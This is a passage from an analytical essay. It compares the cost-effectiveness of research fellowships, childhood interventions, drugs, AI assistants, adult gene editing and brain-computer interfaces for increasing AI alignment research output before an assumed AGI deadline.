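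If applications predict so little about performance, then the roughly 2,000 people MATS turned down in 2026 must include many who would have done as well as those it took. Kidd suggests that many rejected applicants should take a computer science doctorate or build their skills at an ordinary technology company, but admits that this can be deeply unsatisfying for someone who thinks AGI is near. A second programme that took the next 120 people on the list would not have to search for candidates, but it would need mentors.

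### What $1.8 million buys

In the worked example, a childhood programme costing $10 a child would spend $1.8 million on one birth cohort of 180,000. The same money would pay for 44 fellows at $40,800 each. A programme like MATS could take on that many without running out of mentors.

The comparison needs some assumptions. The fellows take part in 2027, and 80% of them, or 35, work in AI safety from the start of 2028. A tenth of those still in the field leave each year. The children are born in 2028 and yield 0.2 researchers, who never leave. These assumptions leave out, for now, the chance that the deadline comes first.

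| Use of $1.8 million | Extra researchers | Researcher-years before 2035 | Researcher-years before 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, 1 in 5 would not have entered otherwise | 7 | 37 | 66 |
| Fellowship, 1 in 20 would not have entered otherwise | 1.8 | 9 | 17 |
| Fellowship, everyone would have entered three months later | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Childhood programme, start at 27 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Childhood programme, start at 22 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
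| Childhood programme, most generous case, start at 22 | 4.5 | 0 | 22 |

The most generous case uses the lasting 5-point gain and the entry rate of one in 100 from the earlier table, and assumes every researcher starts at 22. It beats the two pessimistic fellowship rows by 2055, partly because those rows are so pessimistic, but it produces no researchers before 2050.

Counting only work done before 2055 puts the childhood programme at a disadvantage, because its researchers would mostly work after that. But even if AGI never came and the programme's 0.2 researchers worked for 35 years, they would add only seven researcher-years. The fellowship would add more just by saving 35 people three months each, which is 8.75 researcher-years. It would also add more in total if only one in 50 of its alumni in the field would not have entered without it.

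Allowing for the deadline widens the gap. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the fellowship's one-in-five case gives about 46 researcher-years before the deadline, and the birth cohort gives 0.86. At 10%, the fellowship gives 33 and the birth cohort gives 0.11.

The fellowship's estimate leaves out mentors' time and the new researchers' salaries. If each fellow takes a tenth of a mentor's time for three months, 44 fellows use about one year of a senior researcher's work. At $150,000 a year, salaries for 66 researcher-years come to almost $10 million, far more than the fellowship itself costs. Researchers from the childhood programme would need the same salary per year of work, but later. If AGI never came, counting salaries would bring the cost of a researcher-year to about $180,000 by fellowship and $400,000 by childhood programme, a much smaller difference than in the table, although in that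 case the researchers would not be needed.

The $40,800 per fellow is an actual cost, unlike the $10 per child, but it applies only to the next few dozen fellows. A donor could not train 4,400 fellows with $180 million, because there would not be enough teachers or places for them to work.

That donor could still hire people who already know how to do research. At $300,000 a year, $1.8 million pays for six researcher-years, all of which could be completed by the end of 2028. The birth cohort would take until 2089 to supply seven researcher-years. Leading AI companies pay some researchers far more than $300,000, so the donor might get fewer than six, or have to look for people who care about more than salary.

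## Raising the abilities of adults

The other alternative in the objection's last premise is adult enhancement, which would make existing researchers better at their work without the 18-year wait for children to grow up. But current methods have small effects, mostly on laboratory tests. Methods that might have large effects do not exist yet, and developing one could take as long as raising a child.

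### Drugs, supplements, training and clean air

Stimulants seem to make healthy people try harder without making them better at hard problems. In a 2023 trial by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues, 40 young adults took methylphenidate (Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on separate days, without knowing which was which. Each day they worked on knapsack problems, which meant choosing the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. They spent longer and tried more combinations on the drugs than on the placebo. They found the best answer about as often, roughly half the time, but their answers on the drugs were worth less on average.

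People who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. A lucky placebo day could explain why they fell back towards the average, but not why they fell below it. The study had only 40 people, so the reversal may be a fluke. If it is real, the drugs might make alignment researchers perform worse, since they presumably resemble the people who did well on the placebo.

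Stimulants look slightly better on simpler tests. A 2020 meta-analysis of trials in healthy adults found improvements of about 0.2 standard deviations for methylphenidate and 0.1 for modafinil, with no clear effect for dextroamphetamine. Most of these tests measure something like memory or attention over a few minutes. In a trial with 39 chess players, stimulants made the players think for longer, and they lost more games on time. Modafinil and methylphenidate appeared to help only after the analysis allowed for this. Researchers don't work under a chess clock, so slower thinking might suit them, though the people solving knapsack problems also took longer and did no better for it.

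Creatine is a supplement that helps cells store energy. Julia Sandkühler and colleagues tested it in 2023 on 123 adults, about half of them vegetarians, who took five grams a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six. Participants scored higher on creatine, by the equivalent of about 2.5 IQ points on a short-term memory test and 1 point on a test of abstract reasoning. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the true effect could be zero.

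Cognitive training would mostly make alignment researchers better at the training tasks. People who practise a demanding memory game get much better at it, and early studies suggested that their reasoning also improved. But a 2016 meta-analysis of 87 publications on working-memory training found no convincing evidence of this wider benefit in studies that also gave the comparison group an activity.

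The evidence on air pollution comes closer to real intellectual work. Economists measured the air at three German chess tournaments and used a chess program to check about 30,000 moves by 121 players. When fine particles rose by 10 micrograms per cubic metre, players were about a quarter more likely to make a serious error. But cleaning the air, like removing lead, helps only where there is pollution to remove, so a researcher in a well-filtered office has little to gain.

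None of these studies measured research output over months or years. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen dismisses nootropics (substances people take to think better), brain training and good sleep as "weaksauce". He offers no evidence, but the trials give little reason to disagree with him about drugs or training.

### AI assistants

AI assistants may already increase a researcher's output more than any drug does, but they have not always helped. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did on their own software projects. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still thought it had made them about 20% faster. Self-reported speedups, including those from AI companies, are therefore poor evidence.

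METR's later estimates put the speedup in coding at between 1.04 and 1.2, and probably understate it. If coding takes up a fraction *c* of a project and AI speeds it up by a factor *u*, the whole project speeds up by

S = 1 / (1 − c + c/u)

If coding is half of a researcher's work, METR's range of speedups would raise research output by 2% to 9%, and the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's employees reported would raise it by 60%. Faster coding would add almost nothing to the output of a theorist who hardly codes, and alignment may need that kind of researcher most.

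There is much less evidence on how much AI helps with the rest of research. The best-known study of AI in a working laboratory reported large gains for materials scientists, but in 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it had no confidence in the data. The case studies by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI agents still have trouble with the non-engineering parts of research, although a human using an agent as an assistant can correct its mistakes.

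An AI assistant can also raise a person's output without improving their ability. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI finished only slightly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, against 67% for those who didn't. That is a concern for a field short of people who understand a hard problem deeply, especially when it trains newcomers.

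Donors can do little to speed any of this up, because AI companies already sell the tools to everyone.

### Editing genes in the adult brain

The most ambitious published plan for greatly raising adults' abilities is *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, which the pseudonymous GeneSmith and kman posted on LessWrong in 2023. They wanted to make alignment researchers smarter and then ask them to solve alignment.

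One proposal is to change hundreds or thousands of the genetic variants that affect intelligence in a living person's brain cells. An estimated 10,000 to 24,000 variants affect intelligence, each by about 0.2 IQ points on average, and their effects are thought to mostly add up. Base editors and prime editors would make the changes. These are versions of the gene-editing system CRISPR that don't cut through both strands of DNA, so they are less likely to damage the cell. Tiny bubbles of fat, like those in mRNA vaccines for COVID, would carry the instructions for making the editors through the blood and into the brain.

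An edit in an adult would do less than the same edit in an embryo. GeneSmith and kman assume that half the edits succeed in an average cell, that a variant has half its usual effect in an adult, that the editors can reach 90% of variants, that 98% are safe to target, and that 95% of the benefit remains after accidental damage. The product of these factors is 21% of the embryo effect. If each variant adds 0.2 IQ points in an embryo, 2,500 edits would add about 105 points in an adult (2,500 × 0.2 × 0.21), which is consistent with their claim that a gain of over 100 is possible.

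To choose the right 2,500 variants, they would need genetic data and test scores from about 3 million people. They had intelligence data on about 135,000. With those data, they expected perfect edits in an embryo to add at most about 30 points, or about 6 in an adult.

The most doubtful assumption is that a variant keeps half its effect in adults. In its favour, about 84% of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain, and groups of genes involved in the connections between neurons stay active throughout adulthood. But some genes act mainly early in development. The activity of DCX, which young neurons use as they move into place, falls about 80-fold between the second trimester of pregnancy and age 27. A sceptical reviewer of the post guessed that only 1% to 20% of adult ability remains open to change once the brain has developed. Using that range instead of 50% reduces the gain from 2,500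 edits from 105 points to between 2 and 42.

Another obstacle is how few edits can be made at once. GeneSmith and kman knew of a doctoral student who had made several thousand edits at once in one cell, but only by targeting a gene with several thousand copies. Otherwise, the most they found anyone making at once in a human cell was 31, in a laboratory cell line that is unusually easy to edit. If each edit had the average effect, 31 edits would add a little over one IQ point. Repeated doses could add more, but 2,500 edits at 31 a time would take 81 doses, and the immune system may start attacking the treatment long before then.

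Delivery may be harder still. The editors have to reach most of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells, but the liver traps most of the fat bubbles that carry them first. A laboratory manager who works on modified immune cells for cancer treatment told GeneSmith that choosing and making the edits was relatively easy, but delivering editors inside a living body at scale was hard. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used the same kind of bubble to correct a mutation in a baby with a rare disease, which was impressive, but it took only a single edit and the target was the liver.

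GeneSmith and kman estimated that the first year of laboratory work would cost about $795,000. They planned to start with cells in a dish, then test mice, cows and perhaps chimpanzees, then human patients with a brain disease, and only then try to raise intelligence. Cows are useful because breeders already know many of the variants that affect milk production. They gave themselves a 10% chance of having something ready for human testing within five years, by late 2028. By February 2025, GeneSmith and a cofounder were working on heritable editing, the subject of *How to Make Superbabies*. In 2026 Benson-Tilsen was still asking for good ways to speed up work on delivery. His optimistic upper limit for adult editing is 30 to 45 IQ points.

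### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface reads electrical signals from neurons through electrodes, and in some designs sends signals back. These devices already let paralysed people move a cursor. To make someone more intelligent, an interface would have to transform the signals in a way that helps the brain think, and nobody knows how to write a program that does this.

To get around this, Benson-Tilsen proposes connecting brain tissue to more brain tissue, which he hopes would learn to use the connection by itself. He notes that white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between distant regions matters for intelligence. Electrodes joined by metal wires or optical fibres could add to this wiring. An interface could also link two people's brains, which might require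 only about a hundredth as many connections, though he doubts that it would make either person much better at philosophy.

The main obstacle to enhancing adults with brain interfaces is the number of connections. *not prosthetics*, a 2026 LessWrong post by an author who favours interfaces for enhancement, lists devices being built with about 1,000 electrodes (Neuralink), 1,600 (Paradromics) and 4,000 (Precision Neuroscience). These counts are enough to work out where someone wants to move a cursor or which sound they are trying to make, but the author thinks enhancement would take a few hundred million connections. Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect would probably need at least a million, and warns that present electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

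Going from 4,000 connections to a million takes about 2.4 tenfold increases, and going to 300 million takes about 4.9. Benson-Tilsen expects each tenfold increase to take several years of research. At four years each, the lower target is about 10 years away and the higher one about 20. Researchers would then still have to show that the extra connections make people smarter.

Commercial demand may not advance brain-computer interfaces enough to raise adults' abilities. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* argued that interfaces can attract investors because their uses are easy to understand. But *not prosthetics* suggests that the market rewards devices with a few thousand well-placed electrodes, because adding more makes a device harder to get approved and harder for the body to tolerate. Hundreds of millions of connections would need cables through the skull and probably liquid cooling, which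 the author doubts regulators or insurers would accept. One company, Merge Labs, seems to be aiming for that many, but the author puts its technology at least a decade away with massive help from AI, and 30 years away without it.

In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, Shulman (2023) raises a more basic doubt. He thinks researchers are limited by how fast they think, not by how fast they can get information in and out of their heads, so a faster connection to a computer would not remove the limit. He also expects that no enhancement would let people keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months, so any benefit would have to come from better decisions beforehand, such as aligning the first AGI correctly. An interface that arrived two years after AGI would be of little use, however well it worked.

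### Other ways to change an adult brain

Benson-Tilsen's overview includes several other, less developed methods. One is to find the signalling molecules that control brain development and use them to make an adult brain learn like a child's again. But the adult brain has already removed many of the long connections that a child's brain can use, and a drug may be unable to restore them. Making an adult brain more changeable could also damage what the person already knows or cause mental illness. In 2026 he knew of no work in this area aimed at large gains in intelligence.

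Surgeons could instead transplant at least 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into the brain. Researchers have tried similar transplants on a small scale to treat brain damage, and clusters of human neurons have connected to the brains of mice. But scientists cannot yet grow neurons of high enough quality, and the new cells might need a particular arrangement to be useful. Extra neurons would also not help much if thinking depends mainly on long-distance connections within the brain.

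Brain emulation would copy a person's brain into a computer, where engineers could speed it up and improve it. Scientists have some understanding of what a neuron does in under a second, but know much less about the slower changes involved in learning. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objected that emulation looks closer than he suggests, because the prediction market Manifold gave it a 48% chance by 2039. Another reader replied that such markets are weak evidence about distant events, since traders prefer bets that pay out soon. Benson-Tilsen worries more about safety, because a partly successful emulation could be a major step towards AGI. Shulman agrees that the work could lead to AGI first, and suggests attempting emulation with the help of early AGI.

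### Why a strong adult method could take decades

In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen says he would work on adults if he thought strong enhancement could arrive in less than a couple of decades. He would probably even leave reprogenetics for an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he doubts that adult methods are faster, mostly because of the length and number of the experiments.

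Genetic methods can draw on data from living people, who already differ in their genes and abilities. There is no comparable population of people with different brain implants or doses of a new growth factor. A researcher who treats one volunteer and waits a year has one data point, and the wait may have to be longer because someone with a better brain could need years to develop new ways of thinking. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at mathematics.

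The adult brain is also less flexible than a child's and harder to reach. During childhood, development compensates for small disturbances, so a genetic change still tends to produce a working brain. That development has stopped by adulthood. The skull, the blood-brain barrier and the immune system hinder drugs, cells and electrodes.

Money helps only if experiments can run in parallel. Suppose developers have to try 12 versions of a treatment before one works, and each trial takes two years. One team would need 24 years. Six teams could finish in four, but they would save little time if each trial depended on the results of the last. Funding is also far below the scale of the Manhattan Project. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2–4 million in charitable grants for work on human self-enhancement of all kinds.

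A commenter on the *FAQ* who prefers adult methods argued that they are far more feasible politically and legally because adults can consent and babies cannot. The commenter added that experiments on adults produce results much sooner than experiments on embryos. Benson-Tilsen answered that parents make many choices for children who cannot consent, that laws and attitudes change, and that adult enhancement is far less feasible technically. He accepts that tests on adults are faster from start to finish, but thinks genetic methods mostly don't need such tests because the data already exist.

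He is probably right about the data, but the advantage is smaller than it sounds. Data from existing people link variants to higher scores only within the normal range, so they can't show what happens to a child with hundreds of edits.

Benson-Tilsen concedes that adult methods have another advantage. Even an early, weak version could help the people developing it, whereas a genetic method would first produce babies, who couldn't help until they grew up. People who already understand alignment could also use an adult method themselves.

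A strong method for raising adults' abilities may be the better choice even if it is quite unlikely to work. Suppose it would take 20 years to develop, and a genetic method would take 10. The genetic method would produce its first typical researchers after 38 years, once the children had grown up. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the chance of reaching year 20 before the deadline is 36%, and the chance of reaching year 38 is 14%. If the benefits were equal, the adult method would be the better choice as long as its chance of working was more than 40% of the genetic method's. At a hazard rate of 10% a year, that threshold would fall to 15%.

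Benson-Tilsen might still say that adult methods fall below that line, because he sees a clear technical path for reprogenetics and none for adults. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* gave its 15-year estimate for an adult method a probability of essentially zero. They argued that even a treatment that already worked in chimpanzees would probably take 15 years to adapt and test in humans. They could imagine enhancement in 30 years with radical breakthroughs, but expected such breakthroughs mostly in worlds that already had superintelligent AI.

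### Whether to start with weak methods

Benson-Tilsen would put most of the effort into developing strong methods, which he defines as those that add more than about 37 IQ points. He accepts that weak methods, which add less than 15, ought to be easier to develop.

He thinks the benefits of intelligence accelerate, so raising someone's IQ from 130 to 160 adds far more to the good they can do than raising it from 100 to 130. He also thinks weak methods are harder than they look. The hardest part is finding out what raises general intelligence at all, rather than alertness or mood, and someone who has done that can probably make the method stronger. Many supposed weak methods only correct an impairment, and their effects don't add up well. For example, taking more of a stimulant eventually makes people worse.

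Weak effects are also hard to measure. People improve at IQ tests with practice, so a small gain on the second test may come from practice alone. Self-experimenters are especially likely to fool themselves, and Benson-Tilsen believes many exciting claims from amateurs have turned out to be false. Bowman's trial somewhat supports his scepticism, since it found that a drug can make people work harder without improving the result.

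He calculates that if a tenth of the population gained 7.5 IQ points, about 1.6 times as many people would have an IQ above 160. If only a hundredth gained 45 points, about 50 times as many would. He concludes that a weak method needs very roughly 100 times as many users as a strong one to have the same effect on the number of people with very high IQs.

This calculation is more relevant to producing a new generation of geniuses than to improving a field of a few thousand people, some of whom already have rare ability. A donor or employer can reach those people directly, so making them slightly better does not require mass adoption. Benson-Tilsen doubts that a small gain for a few hundred people would matter much, but that depends on who those people are. He also says he would welcome a weak method that worked, and suspects that a persistent, well-organised search might find one.

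His objections to adult methods mostly do not apply to environmental measures in childhood. Iodised salt already exists, requires no brain surgery, and acts while the brain is still developing. Trials with control groups can measure its effect without asking anyone to judge their own intelligence. It also scales better than any adult method, since a government can add iodine to nearly everyone's food.

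His objections to weak methods do apply. Iodizing salt and removing lead only correct impairments, their gains are small, and they are not early versions of stronger methods. Experiments are also slow for adult methods, and would be even slower for a new childhood measure. A trial of a supplement in pregnancy takes about eight years to give its first IQ result, which is enough time to run four two-year trials in adults one after another.

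### A small gain now or a larger one in 25 years

Suppose a treatment raised the IQ of 1,000 working alignment researchers by 1 point from 2027. The alternative is to give a larger gain to 1,000 people who will become alignment researchers 25 years later. If output rises in proportion to the IQ gain, the later group needs about 2 points to match the earlier one at a hazard rate of 3%, 3.6 points at 5% and 14 points at 10%. A childhood measure that added 4 points would therefore be slightly better than the adult treatment at 5% and much worse at 10%.

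That comparison makes the childhood route look better than it is, because nobody knows which babies will become alignment researchers. If each American birth cohort supplies 20, as assumed earlier, a programme would have to cover every birth in the country for 50 years to reach 1,000 future researchers. The adult treatment could reach 1,000 current researchers through their employers in a few weeks.

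The table compares more realistic programmes that run for ten years from 2027. The estimates are based on the assumption that output rises by 1% per IQ point, and they include only work done before the deadline. The childhood programme reaches 180,000 births a year and costs $18 million in total.

| Programme | Extra researcher-years at a 5% hazard rate | At a 10% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 IQ point for 1,000 researchers | 76 | 59 |
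| AI assistants that raise 1,000 researchers' output by 2% | 152 | 117 |
| AI assistants that raise it by 9% | 690 | 530 |
| Childhood programme, lasting gain of 3 points | 7 | 0.7 |
| Childhood programme, most generous case | 155 | 16 |

In the generous case, improving childhood conditions does more than the 1-point treatment at a 5% hazard rate, but that case's assumptions are too optimistic to rely on. In the ordinary case, the 1-point treatment does about 11 times as much as improving childhood conditions at a 5% hazard rate, and about 80 times as much at 10%.

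Nobody has shown that any pill would raise a researcher's IQ by even 1 point. But adult methods can be worth trying even if they are unlikely to work. If creatine costs $100 a year per person, supplying 1,000 researchers for ten years costs $1 million. With a 10% chance that it adds a point and that the point improves research, the expected gain is 7.6 researcher-years at the 5% rate, slightly more than the ordinary childhood programme achieves for 18 times the money. Researchers can buy creatine themselves, so a donor is hardly necessary.

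The comparison changes if alignment depends on rare insight. An extra point of IQ, a faster way to write code or a childhood gain of 3 points would then achieve almost nothing, and only a method with a large effect would help. Suppose such a method has a 10% chance of adding 30 points for 1,000 researchers after 20 years, and that output doubles with every 10 points. At an annual hazard rate of 5%, the expected gain would be about 250 researcher-years in the first year. If output rises by only 1% per point, the gain would be about 11 researcher-years. The case for a long and uncertain development programme therefore depends heavily on how steeply the value of alignment research rises with ability, which nobody has measured.

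Any method for adults also has to help alignment researchers without giving the same advantage to the people making AI more capable. A treatment with a private supply might do this for a while, but creatine and AI assistants cannot, because anyone can buy them. If the deadline depends on how fast AI developers work, speeding them up would bring it closer and offset part of the gain in the table.
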